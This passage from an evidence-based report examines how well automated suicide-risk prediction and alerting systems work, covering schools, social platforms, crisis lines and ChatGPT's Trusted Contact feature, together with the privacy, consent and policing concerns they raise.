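| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

In the cohort studies, the programs had rated as low risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or harmed themselves. Spittal and colleagues conclude that machine learning predicts no better than the older questionnaires did. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, so even these figures may be too favourable.

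The 6% for suicide also depends on an average base rate of 0.7%, which is high. In three of the American studies, each with more than two million records, the precision for suicide within 90 days was 0.3%. In one of those studies, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores came before 48% of the suicides, almost ten times what chance would predict. Yet only about one in 300 of those high-scoring visits was followed by a suicide within 90 days.

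A newer study had the same problem. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds* reports on 89,957 patients at 12 hospitals in the Boston area. Spittal and colleagues list a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 87% for that study's model, but a precision of only 2.2% for self-harm within 180 days. This means nearly all of a program's alarms can be false even if it improves on clinicians' predictions.

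### One million adults

Suppose a program scores one million adults with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, which is better than the average program in the cohort studies. Suppose also that 6,000 of these adults attempt suicide in the following year and 140 die by suicide. The program's results differ greatly depending on whether it is meant to predict attempts or deaths.

| | Attempts in a year | Deaths in a year | Deaths in one week |
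|---|---|---|---|
| People it should flag | 6,000 | 140 | 2.7 |
| Correctly flagged (80%) | 4,800 | 112 | 2.2 |
| Missed (20%) | 1,200 | 28 | 0.5 |
| Wrongly flagged (5% of everyone else) | 49,700 | 49,993 | about 50,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.8% | 0.22% | about 1 in 23,000 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from one column to the next, because nearly everyone in the population is a non-case in all three. Only the number of true cases shrinks. (The 6,000 is a cautious figure. At the 0.9% that American adults reported for 2025, there would be 9,000 people who attempted suicide, and about 13% of the flags would be right.)

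Better software helps less than one might hope. For half of its flags to be right about deaths within a year, at the same sensitivity, the program could wrongly flag only 112 of the 999,860 people who don't die by suicide, which is a specificity of about 99.99%. To warn of deaths in the coming week, it would also have to score everyone weekly. Without the higher specificity, each round would raise about 50,000 more false alarms, many of them about the same people.

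How often a program's flags are right depends more on the base rate than on anything a programmer is likely to do. Spittal and colleagues calculated the results for a program whose flags multiply the odds by ten, roughly the best average they found. In the general population, 0.1% of its flags would be right about suicide within a year. Among people who had just left hospital after self-harm, 17% would be right about suicide and 66% about another episode of self-harm. However, hospitals already know who these patients are and can offer all of them help without a program.

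Rarity would affect people in the same way. If each of the million adults had one friend who was as accurate as the program, about 50,000 friends would worry about someone who wasn't going to attempt suicide that year. These false alarms are still no reason to avoid asking, because a mistaken question does so little harm.

### When a flag that is usually wrong is still useful

The same reasoning applies to a program's flags. Let p be the chance that a flag is right, B the benefit of responding to someone who is in danger, and C the cost of responding to someone who isn't, including any harm to that person. Responding does more good than harm on average if

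p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (B + C)

With invented values for B and C, the formula gives a minimum precision for each response:

| Response | Benefit compared with cost | Share of flags that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly message asking how someone is | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
| A phone call from a counsellor | 50 to 1 | 2% |
| Police at the door | 4 to 1 | 20% |

If 8.8% of flags are right, the message and the phone call are worthwhile on these numbers, but sending the police is not. People will reasonably disagree about the ratios. For example, someone who has had a frightening encounter with the police would consider a mistaken visit much more harmful.

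The benefit also depends on whether the response works. If counsellors spent half an hour on each of the 54,500 flags for attempts, they would need about 27,000 hours a year, or some 16 full-time staff. If their calls prevented one in 20 of the 4,800 attempts, each prevented attempt would take about 114 hours of work, which a health service might well consider good value. If the calls prevented none, the hours would be wasted however accurate the program was. Some calls would also come months too early, because each flag covers a whole year and doesn't show when in that year the danger will come.

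Whoever runs a program can change its threshold for flagging someone. Nock and colleagues used patients' records and 20 of their answers to predict suicide attempts within a month, and their results show the effect of changing the threshold. The test group was small, so the figures are rough.

| Share of patients flagged | Share of attempts caught (sensitivity) | Share of flags that were right (precision) |
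|---|---|---|
| 9% | 27% | 40% |
| 29% | 65% | 31% |
| 56% | 94% | 23% |
| 100% | 100% | 14% |

A hospital with a few places in an expensive programme might choose the first row, but it would miss nearly three-quarters of the patients who went on to attempt suicide. The last row is best for cheap help. Nock and colleagues argue that even the patients with the lowest scores were at high enough risk to justify a safety plan or follow-up calls, so an emergency department can offer these to everyone without a prediction.

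The threshold can also be built into the questions. Daray and colleagues report that using the Columbia scale has been associated with fewer unnecessary emergency referrals, because it lets staff refer only people with a specific plan or intent, rather than everyone with a passing thought of death. People with passing thoughts still need someone to talk to, even if they don't need emergency care.

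Researchers disagree most about using models to guide expensive or intrusive treatment. Nock and colleagues think their model could direct hospital care to the patients who need it most. Spittal and colleagues think such models are too inaccurate for that, because most of the people who will come to harm fall below the high-risk threshold, and most of those above it may get treatment they don't need. They also worry that a "low risk" label falsely reassures staff.

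Spittal and colleagues also cite a simulation that supports using these programs. For a program with 95% specificity, follow-up contact was cost-effective if sensitivity was at least 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, if it was at least 36%. The average programs in their own cohort studies meet both thresholds. But a program can be cost-effective without being the best way to choose patients, because a clinic can get good value from treating the people it flags and still fail the larger number it doesn't flag. To both groups of researchers, the case for assessing and helping everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm seems stronger, at least where the help is cheap.

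### Uneven errors

A program's average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Spittal and colleagues' table includes a model tested on 16,835 patients of an American Indian health service in the southwestern United States. It caught 37% of those who harmed themselves within 90 days and wrongly flagged 28% of the others. Of the patients it flagged, 2.5% harmed themselves, compared with 1.9% of all patients, so a flag indicated only a slightly higher risk than average. In another American study, a model caught 49% of the mental health outpatients who harmed themselves within 90 days and wrongly flagged only 8% of the others. The two studies used different models and different patients, so ethnicity may not explain the gap. But if a health service relied on the second result to buy software for the first group, the software could perform much worse than expected.

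Programs that read messages have the additional problem that groups of people use words differently. Bloom and colleagues found that the lexicon they built for adolescents' typing worked better on it than lexicons not designed for adolescents. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* (2026) adds that young people may communicate suicidal thoughts indirectly, in ways that depend on the social situation at that moment.

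Dialect could cause similar errors. In Ireland, "deadly" can mean "excellent", so a lexicon that counted it as a word about death might flag a teenager in Dublin for praising a concert. Suppose the program in the population example had a specificity of 95% for speakers of one dialect and 90% for speakers of another. Speakers of the second dialect would get false alarms twice as often, and 4.6% of the flags about them would be right, compared with 8.8% for speakers of the first. A program could also miss people who express despair in dialect phrases that were rare in its training data. None of the comparisons described here reports error rates by dialect, so the size of the problem is unknown.

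Some groups are missing from the tests. Thomas and colleagues included only female users of the crisis service, partly because they made up more than 85% of its contacts. Nock and colleagues required patients to be able to read English.

American men die by suicide at nearly four times the rate of women, so if a program predicted suicide deaths with the same sensitivity and specificity for both, its flags would be correct nearly four times as often for men. No choice of thresholds can make sensitivity, specificity and precision all equal for both groups while the base rates differ and the program makes mistakes, so somebody has to decide which of the three should be equal.

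A false alarm can also harm some people more than others. Daray and colleagues mention stigma and possible consequences at work, particularly for soldiers on active duty and others in sensitive jobs. A mistaken flag might lead to one awkward phone call for a student but put a soldier's career at risk, and a soldier who knows that may stop writing honestly to anyone.

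## What happens after an alert in schools, on social platforms and in chatbots

Whether an alert helps depends on who receives it and what that person does next. In the systems that organisations have used, alerts have gone to friends, parents, school officials, company reviewers, the police or crisis counsellors. These recipients differ in what they know about the person at risk and what they can do late at night. For most of these systems, nobody has shown that the alerts leave people better off.

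### Alerts to friends and parents

Samaritans Radar came closest to giving friends the help they lack. Samaritans, a British and Irish helpline charity, launched the app in late October 2014. Once a Twitter user signed up, it scanned the public tweets of everyone they followed. If a tweet contained a preset phrase about feeling depressed, lonely or in need of help, the app emailed the user a link to the tweet and advice on how to respond.

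The app read people's tweets without their consent and didn't tell them when it sent an alert about them. Samaritans argued that the tweets were public and that users could have read them anyway. Critics replied that a bully or former partner could sign up as easily as a friend and learn when the person was at their lowest. Samaritans suspended the app within two weeks and later closed it permanently. It ran too briefly for anyone to find out whether its alerts led to useful conversations.

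Instagram's current alerts go only to parents in families that use its parental supervision tools, and teenagers know about the alerts in advance. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), Instagram sends an alert when a teenager repeatedly tries to search for terms about suicide or self-harm within a short period. Instagram already blocks such searches and shows helplines instead. The parent gets an email, text or WhatsApp message, as well as an in-app notification that explains what happened and offers expert advice on how to talk about it. The alerts began in four English-speaking countries and have been available worldwide since August 2026. Ortutay (2026) reported that Meta announced them while it was on trial over harm to children.

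Meta says it chose a threshold of "a few searches" after analysing how people search and consulting its advisers. It accepts that some alerts will reach parents who have no real cause for concern, but hasn't said how many. A teenager may have been looking for help for a friend, for example. Such an alert doesn't matter much if the parent asks about it calmly, but it could matter a great deal if the parent punishes the teenager.

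Many parents could learn something new from the alerts, since half of the parents in the study by Jones and colleagues didn't know that their child had thought of suicide. But only one kind of search in one app triggers them. Even on Google, more than a third of the young people in the study by Moon and colleagues had made no suicide-related searches before they went into hospital. A parent who has turned on the alerts and received none has therefore learned very little, and still has good reason to ask their child about suicidal thoughts.

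### When a platform calls for help

In 2017, Facebook began testing a program to scan posts for signs of suicidal intent, and later that year extended it to most countries outside the European Union. The program also scanned the comments under a post, since several friends asking "Are you OK?" would suggest that something was wrong, so it relied partly on friends having already noticed. Facebook's staff reviewed the flagged posts and could show the writer helplines, suggest contacting a friend, or, if the danger seemed immediate, ask the local emergency services to find the person.

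In November 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people over the previous year. Meta said in 2026 that it still alerts emergency services when it learns that someone is at imminent risk, and that this has saved lives. That is probably true, given the number of visits. But the figure doesn't show how many of the 3,500 were in danger, how many visits frightened people who were not in danger, or how people fared in the following months. Meta has published no outcome study that would answer these questions.

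### School monitoring software

Software that monitors pupils' accounts is now common in US schools. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, identified 14 companies that sell it to schools, and cited a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools used it. Usually, a school gives the company access to pupils' accounts or devices, and a program scans emails, documents, searches or chats. When it flags something, the company sends school staff the text and the pupil's name.

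Twelve of the 14 companies said they monitor pupils around the clock, including outside school. Only six reported having a team of people who review flags. Two said their own staff respond to crises and can call the police at their discretion.

The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the records. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that the monitoring company Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 triggered by homework. One former student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

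These figures cover every kind of alert, including those for violence and nudity, so they aren't the error rate for suicide alerts. If a third of the suicide alerts were worth following up, that would be a good result for such a rare event. Lawrence officials also said the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, though that is their own assessment.

The number of alerts a school receives depends heavily on how it uses the software. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about roughly 10% of pupils within a year, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times*. At an arts school in the same district, the figure was about 25%. That school may have more pupils who are in distress or who write stories with unhappy scenes. Polk County in Florida, with more than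 100,000 pupils, reported fewer than 500 alerts over four years.

The counselling director of a Missouri school district said alerts took up about a quarter of his working hours and about a third of other counsellors' time (Reason, 2024). Some of that time presumably went to pupils who needed it, but counsellors can't talk to pupils while they are checking a flagged history essay. Benjamin Boudreaux, an ethics researcher at the research organisation RAND, says in The Independent's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* that where schools have too few counsellors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention".

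School staff who defend the software mostly say it finds pupils they would otherwise have missed. RAND researchers wrote in Time that one superintendent told them the software can identify at-risk students whom staff don't already know about. In The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, a school staff member says one product caught problems "before their behavior started to change on the outside". A counsellor in Vancouver valued even the less serious alerts because they gave her a reason to meet a student she didn't know.

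These accounts are believable, and they fit the evidence that pupils type things they don't say. But staff tend to remember the alerts that identified a pupil at risk. To judge what the software adds, staff would also need to know which of these pupils a friend or teacher would have referred a week later anyway, and which pupils at risk the software missed.

### Sorting the queue at a crisis service

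People who text a crisis service have already asked for help, so a program there has the much easier task of sorting them by who needs a counsellor's answer first. Crisis Text Line, a large American service, has for years ranked waiting texters by estimated risk instead of order of arrival.

In an invented example, 20 people are waiting, one of them is in immediate danger, and a counsellor becomes free every two minutes. If counsellors answer in order of arrival, the person in danger waits 21 minutes on average. If a program moves that person and three wrongly flagged people to the front, the person in danger waits five minutes on average. If it misses that person and moves four others to the front, that wait rises to 25 minutes. Everyone still gets an answer, so mistakes that would be unacceptable in a program that calls the police can be acceptable in a triage program.

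Broadbent, Grespan and colleagues, in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, compared a neural network with a simpler program that counted words, using past conversations from a regional text-based crisis service. The neural network missed fewer at-risk people. When the researchers read the conversations it had misclassified, they found signs of suicidality in 60.6% of those counted as false alarms. Of the conversations it had missed, 75% contained some discussion of suicide, but in 62.5% the person's initial concerns had been resolved by the end. Some of the labels may therefore have been wrong, rather than the program. However, a triage program sees only the first messages, and Wang and colleagues found that models do much worse on the opening of a conversation.

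Triage has also been used outside crisis lines. In 2023, researchers working with Cerebral, an American telehealth company, reported that a program that moved possible crisis messages to the top of the staff's queue had cut response times from hours to minutes. Hearing from a clinician sooner is a real benefit to someone in danger, but the researchers did not establish whether fewer patients attempted suicide.

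### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

These systems all look for suicidal thoughts in text that people wrote for another person or purpose. A chatbot user, however, may be telling the program about those thoughts directly.

Sophie Rottenberg, an American former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR published by MPR News, describes the months before her death. She had moved back in with her parents and was looking for a job. They knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, which seemed natural in the circumstances, and by late November she was using the word "depression". Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. Both parents took her to doctors and sat with her on slow mornings. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know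 that she was suicidal.

Months after Rottenberg's death, the friend asked to look at her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Much of it was about everyday things such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg had also used a prompt that people share on Reddit to make the chatbot act as a therapist called Harry, and had told it about her suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT replied that she was brave to tell it and gave her a six-step plan, which included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling the 988 crisis line. NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted the line.

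Rottenberg had said plainly that she was having suicidal thoughts, so no algorithm was needed to interpret her words, but the disclosure went no further. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, said the chatbot had responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have asked what the thoughts had been like that day, when they began and what had happened just before, and explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist.

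Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached the people around her. That may be true, because a disclosure that brings some relief could reduce the need to make another, but one case can't settle it. In studies that mostly predate such chatbots, Hallford and colleagues found no documented disclosure for close to 60% of people who had died by suicide. Rottenberg was also deeply ashamed of struggling, according to her mother, and shame kept people silent long before chatbots existed.

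Other families have sued AI companies, claiming that chatbots encouraged or supported a relative's suicide. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, and Reiley campaigns for regulation instead.

### How many people tell a chatbot

The only large estimate comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". That is about 1.35 million people a week, based on the figure of 900 million weekly users that MPR News uses.

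OpenAI says its 0.15% estimate may change materially as its methods improve. It also says in a footnote that a system that catches a useful share of rare conversations will also flag some conversations wrongly. The estimate could therefore include many people who are writing fiction or exaggerating, and miss people who only hint. It covers users who wrote about planning or intent, so it also excludes many with passing thoughts of death.

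The figure isn't evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, either. In the US survey, 1.8% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If ChatGPT's users made plans at the same rate, and those who did wrote to it about them in four or five weeks of the year, about 0.15% of users would do so in any given week. The comparison is rough because it applies an American rate to users worldwide, but it suggests that the figure is about what one would expect if people with suicidal plans often mention them to a chatbot. If they do, chatbots receive more of these disclosures than any helpline could.

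### The trusted contact

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began offering adult users a way to connect such conversations with someone they know. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept it. Either of them can end the arrangement later.
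3. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also think there may be a serious concern, the contact gets a brief email, text or notification in the app.

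The message tells the contact that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, encourages them to check in, and links to advice on how to have the conversation. It includes no quotations or transcript, so the contact has to ask the person about it, which they should do anyway.

The design deals with several obstacles that Owens and colleagues found. The contact has permission to know, so they don't face the dilemma of the man who had promised his partner he would keep quiet. The contact also knows that trained reviewers took the conversation seriously, which makes it harder to dismiss as the effect of drink or a bad day. An hour is quick enough for many spells of suicidal thinking, but too slow for people who go from deciding to acting within minutes, as most of the Innsbruck patients said they had.

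Human review limits how far the system can grow. If every user had a contact and reviewers had to look at all 1.35 million people a week, they would receive about 8,000 cases an hour. OpenAI's threshold for "a serious safety concern" may be much higher than the one used for its estimate, but a small team can probably keep up only while few users have signed up.

It is unknown how many ChatGPT users have adopted the feature. An OpenAI spokesperson described "good adoption" to NPR without giving a figure. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter asked her editor and several other ChatGPT users, and none had heard about the feature from the app. Neither had a colleague who created a new account. When she asked, the chatbot first replied that she might be thinking of a different app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work with voice conversations, and that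 ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts.

That is late to set up the feature, and Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered it before any emergency. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubted that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would respond to a chatbot's suggestion, because they often believe they are a burden. Wilcox had also pointed out to MPR News that a user can switch to an account with no contact, and that being turned down by the person they chose could add to their distress. She would prefer a trained person to join the conversation.

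Whiteside was more positive. She tried the feature and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups she ran earlier in the year, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt said they would like to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

The feature did not exist when Rottenberg died. To use it, she would have had to choose one of the people she was hiding her thoughts from. She might have done so the previous summer, when she was travelling and seemed well. Two friends can make the same arrangement without an app by agreeing, on a good day, that either may ask the other about suicide and involve someone else if the answer is yes.

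### Other chatbots and the law

OpenAI alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. Meta planned to add similar alerts during 2026 for teenagers' conversations with its AI. In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that triggers a banner with helplines in its chatbot, Claude, when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm.

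Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools, checks with the student before it alerts anyone. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, when its software detects possible risk, the chatbot tells the student that it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly. If the student says yes and confirms a severe issue, they answer a standard set of questions, such as the Columbia scale, and get a hotline number and help with a safety plan. The company also notifies school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. A follow-up question is an easy way to rule out song lyrics and jokes, and people's own answers were the best predictor in the Boston emergency department. The weakness is that a student at risk may say no because they know the school will hear about a yes, and it may then take a day for anyone to read the chat.

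MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists eleven American states that had passed laws by the middle of 2026 on companion chatbots, which simulate a human relationship. The laws in the table all require companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

| State | In force from | What happens if a company breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
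| New York | November 2025 | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Users can sue |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Users can sue |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation |

New York puts the fines towards suicide prevention but doesn't require companies to report anything, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains. California will require companies to report annually on their safety procedures and crisis referrals from July 2027, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the three West Coast laws share a basic framework but differ in timing, safety obligations and protections for minors.

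The reports should finally show how often chatbots refer people to crisis services, but not whether anyone called. Rottenberg received such a referral more than a year before California's law took effect, so a company could comply fully with the law and still leave someone in the same position.

The newer laws also cover the design of chatbots. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Oregon and Washington address features meant to keep users engaged. A chatbot designed to prolong conversations may be less likely to refer the user to someone else. Since July 2026, Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Courts may have to decide how such a rule applies to a persona like Harry, which the user asked for.

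### Whether anyone is better off

No published trial or evaluation shows that scanning private messages, social media posts or chatbot conversations reduces suicide attempts or deaths. The Independent reports that no independent study has found a measurable fall in student suicides from school monitoring software, and that in 2023 RAND researchers found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or harms.

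Gaggle has told school districts that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, according to the digital rights group EFF, which calls the method behind the number shaky. A rough calculation supports EFF. If Gaggle had monitored six million pupils for all six years, and they would otherwise have died by suicide at the rate of the whole US population, 14 per 100,000 a year, there would have been about 5,000 deaths. That is fewer than Gaggle says it prevented, even though the rate is too high for schoolchildren. The company may be counting every alert that staff considered serious as a life saved, but most people in serious danger survive without an alert.

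Some research uses later alerts to measure outcomes. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, published in 2021, used data from Bark, another school monitoring company. It found that signs such as online bullying tended to come before severe alerts about suicide or self-harm. Because the severe alerts came from the same monitoring system, the study shows that some alerts predict others, but not how many of the pupils attempted suicide.

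OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT measure the quality of its replies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated model gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of the company's guidelines on suicide and self-harm. Clinicians also compared the model's answers in difficult conversations with those of an older model and found 52% fewer undesirable ones. They agreed on 71% to 77% of their ratings, so clinicians often differ on what a good reply is. Better replies are worth having, but Rottenberg's conversations contained sensible advice that, according to her mother, she was unable to act on.

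REACH VET, the nearest thing to a tested system, uses health records instead of messages. The health system for US veterans has run it since 2017. Each month a statistical model scores patients' records to identify the 0.1% at highest risk at each site. A coordinator passes the names to the patients' clinicians, who review their care and contact them. In a 2021 evaluation in *JAMA Network Open*, McCarthy and colleagues compared patients the programme had identified with patients just below the threshold, and with similar patients from before it began. Patients in the programme kept more appointments, were more likely to have a new safety plan, had fewer psychiatric admissions, and had about 5% fewer recorded suicide attempts. The evaluation did not find fewer deaths.

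A 5% reduction is small, and the study wasn't a randomised trial. But clinicians in closer contact with patients usually hear about more of their attempts, so the true reduction may have been a little larger. The programme had advantages that a messaging app lacks. The veterans were already patients, their clinicians had their histories, and someone had the job of calling them.

The help a caller can offer also matters. In 2018 Stanley and colleagues compared suicidal patients at several veterans' emergency departments. At some, staff helped patients write a safety plan and then telephoned them. Over the next six months, 3.0% of those patients attempted suicide or showed other suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at hospitals that gave the usual care.

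In a large trial by Simon and colleagues (2022), offering extra support did not reduce self-harm. The trial randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire to usual care, an offer of support from a care manager (mostly through online messages), or an offer of a short online course in coping skills. Over 18 months, 3.1% of the usual-care group harmed themselves, compared with 3.3% of those offered a care manager and 3.9% of those offered the course. The difference between the course and usual-care groups was barely statistically significant.

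A health system's message to a stranger is very different from a friend's call, so the trial is no reason for a friend to avoid calling. But it is a reason not to assume that automatic messages sent to a million people are harmless.

A company or school district could test whether alerts work by introducing them in some places before others, in random order, and comparing the suicide attempts that hospitals record. RAND's researchers recommend that districts at least track what happens to students after an alert, according to K-12 Dive. Alerts haven't been properly tested, although thousands of American districts already use such software and have enough students for a test.

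### Consent, privacy and the police

People object to some of these systems much more than to others, largely because of who has agreed to them.

| System | Who has agreed | Who receives the alert | Whether a person checks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | The friend who signed up | That friend | No |
| Instagram alerts | Families using supervision | A parent | Meta describes no check |
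| Facebook's detection | Users, through the general terms | Facebook's staff, sometimes emergency services | Yes |
| School software | The school | School staff, sometimes police | At some companies |
| Crisis service triage | The person asked for help | A counsellor | The counsellor reads the messages |
| Trusted Contact | The user and the contact | The contact | Yes |

Parents told reporters that nobody had informed them about the schools' monitoring software, or that the notice was buried in a long form, The Independent reports. Some schools refuse to let families opt out. Defenders reply that school computers were never private, and a school board member in Lawrence spoke of "the trade for the greater good". O'Daffer and colleagues cite research in which most parents and teachers supported monitoring for risk of harm, while students were divided. They also point out that students whose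 only computer is the school's are monitored more closely than their classmates.

Current and former students in Lawrence have sued their school district, saying that the monitoring is unconstitutional. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district stopped using Gaggle and asked the court to dismiss the case, but that it had switched to a similar product.

A system that collects what teenagers write in distress can also leak it. When reporters asked the Vancouver district for records, officials accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, some about suicide attempts. Anyone with the link could open them without a password. Gaggle has since made the links require a login after 72 hours. It says they have to stay open until then so that school staff who get an alert on their phones late at night can respond quickly. Requiring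 a login from the start would better protect students' privacy but could slow that response, although phones can store a login.

In some of the documents, students had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender. At least six Vancouver students were potentially outed to school officials this way. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate reported that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to their family. The school board there stopped using the software, judging that it wasn't worth damaging students' relationships with adults. Gaggle announced in 2023 that it had removed words such as "gay" and "lesbian" from its list of flagged words. That reduces needless flags, but an alert about self-harm may still out a student who wrote about their sexuality or gender as the reason. School staff can respond to the danger without telling parents everything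 the student wrote.

The hardest cases involve the police. In Polk County, nearly 500 alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a Florida law, about one for every seven alerts. Sam Boyd, a lawyer quoted by Lurye, says many children remember such examinations as traumatic. Some of the children may have been in serious danger, but the published figures don't show how many. Lurye also reports that monitoring software can notify the police and the school at the same time, so officers may be on their way before anyone who knows the pupil has read the message.

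Reason reports that a school counsellor told one girl's mother she had felt she had no choice but to call the police, because she could not have forgiven herself if she had done nothing and the girl had hurt herself. Her fear is understandable, but the mother had to deal with the visit. Gaggle's chief executive says the aim is to step in early, before a problem reaches the police. Schools could help by arranging in advance for a trained person to phone the family at night, and by calling the police only when someone is in immediate danger and nobody else can reach them.

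### Whether people stop writing

People who know that software is monitoring them may say less, or say it somewhere else. That would be worse than a false alarm, because a friend or teacher who might have noticed something would also lose the chance. Young people in an interview study, *Digital lifelines, data landmines*, said they would avoid telling teachers about serious mental health concerns because the teacher might have to alert a parent. They were talking about teachers, but software that alerts adults automatically gives them the same reason to stay silent. In Durham, one student raised a similar worry with the board about losing trust in teachers.

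Nobody has measured how many pupils move to a personal phone once they learn how the school's software works, and a school can't tell these pupils from those with nothing to hide by looking at its records. Defenders of monitoring can point out that pupils in monitored districts still write about suicide on school accounts, and some may half hope that an adult will see it. The adolescents in the study by Bloom and colleagues also typed suicidal disclosures after agreeing to let an app record their typing. But they had volunteered for research, and a disclosure didn't usually lead to a visit to the principal's office.
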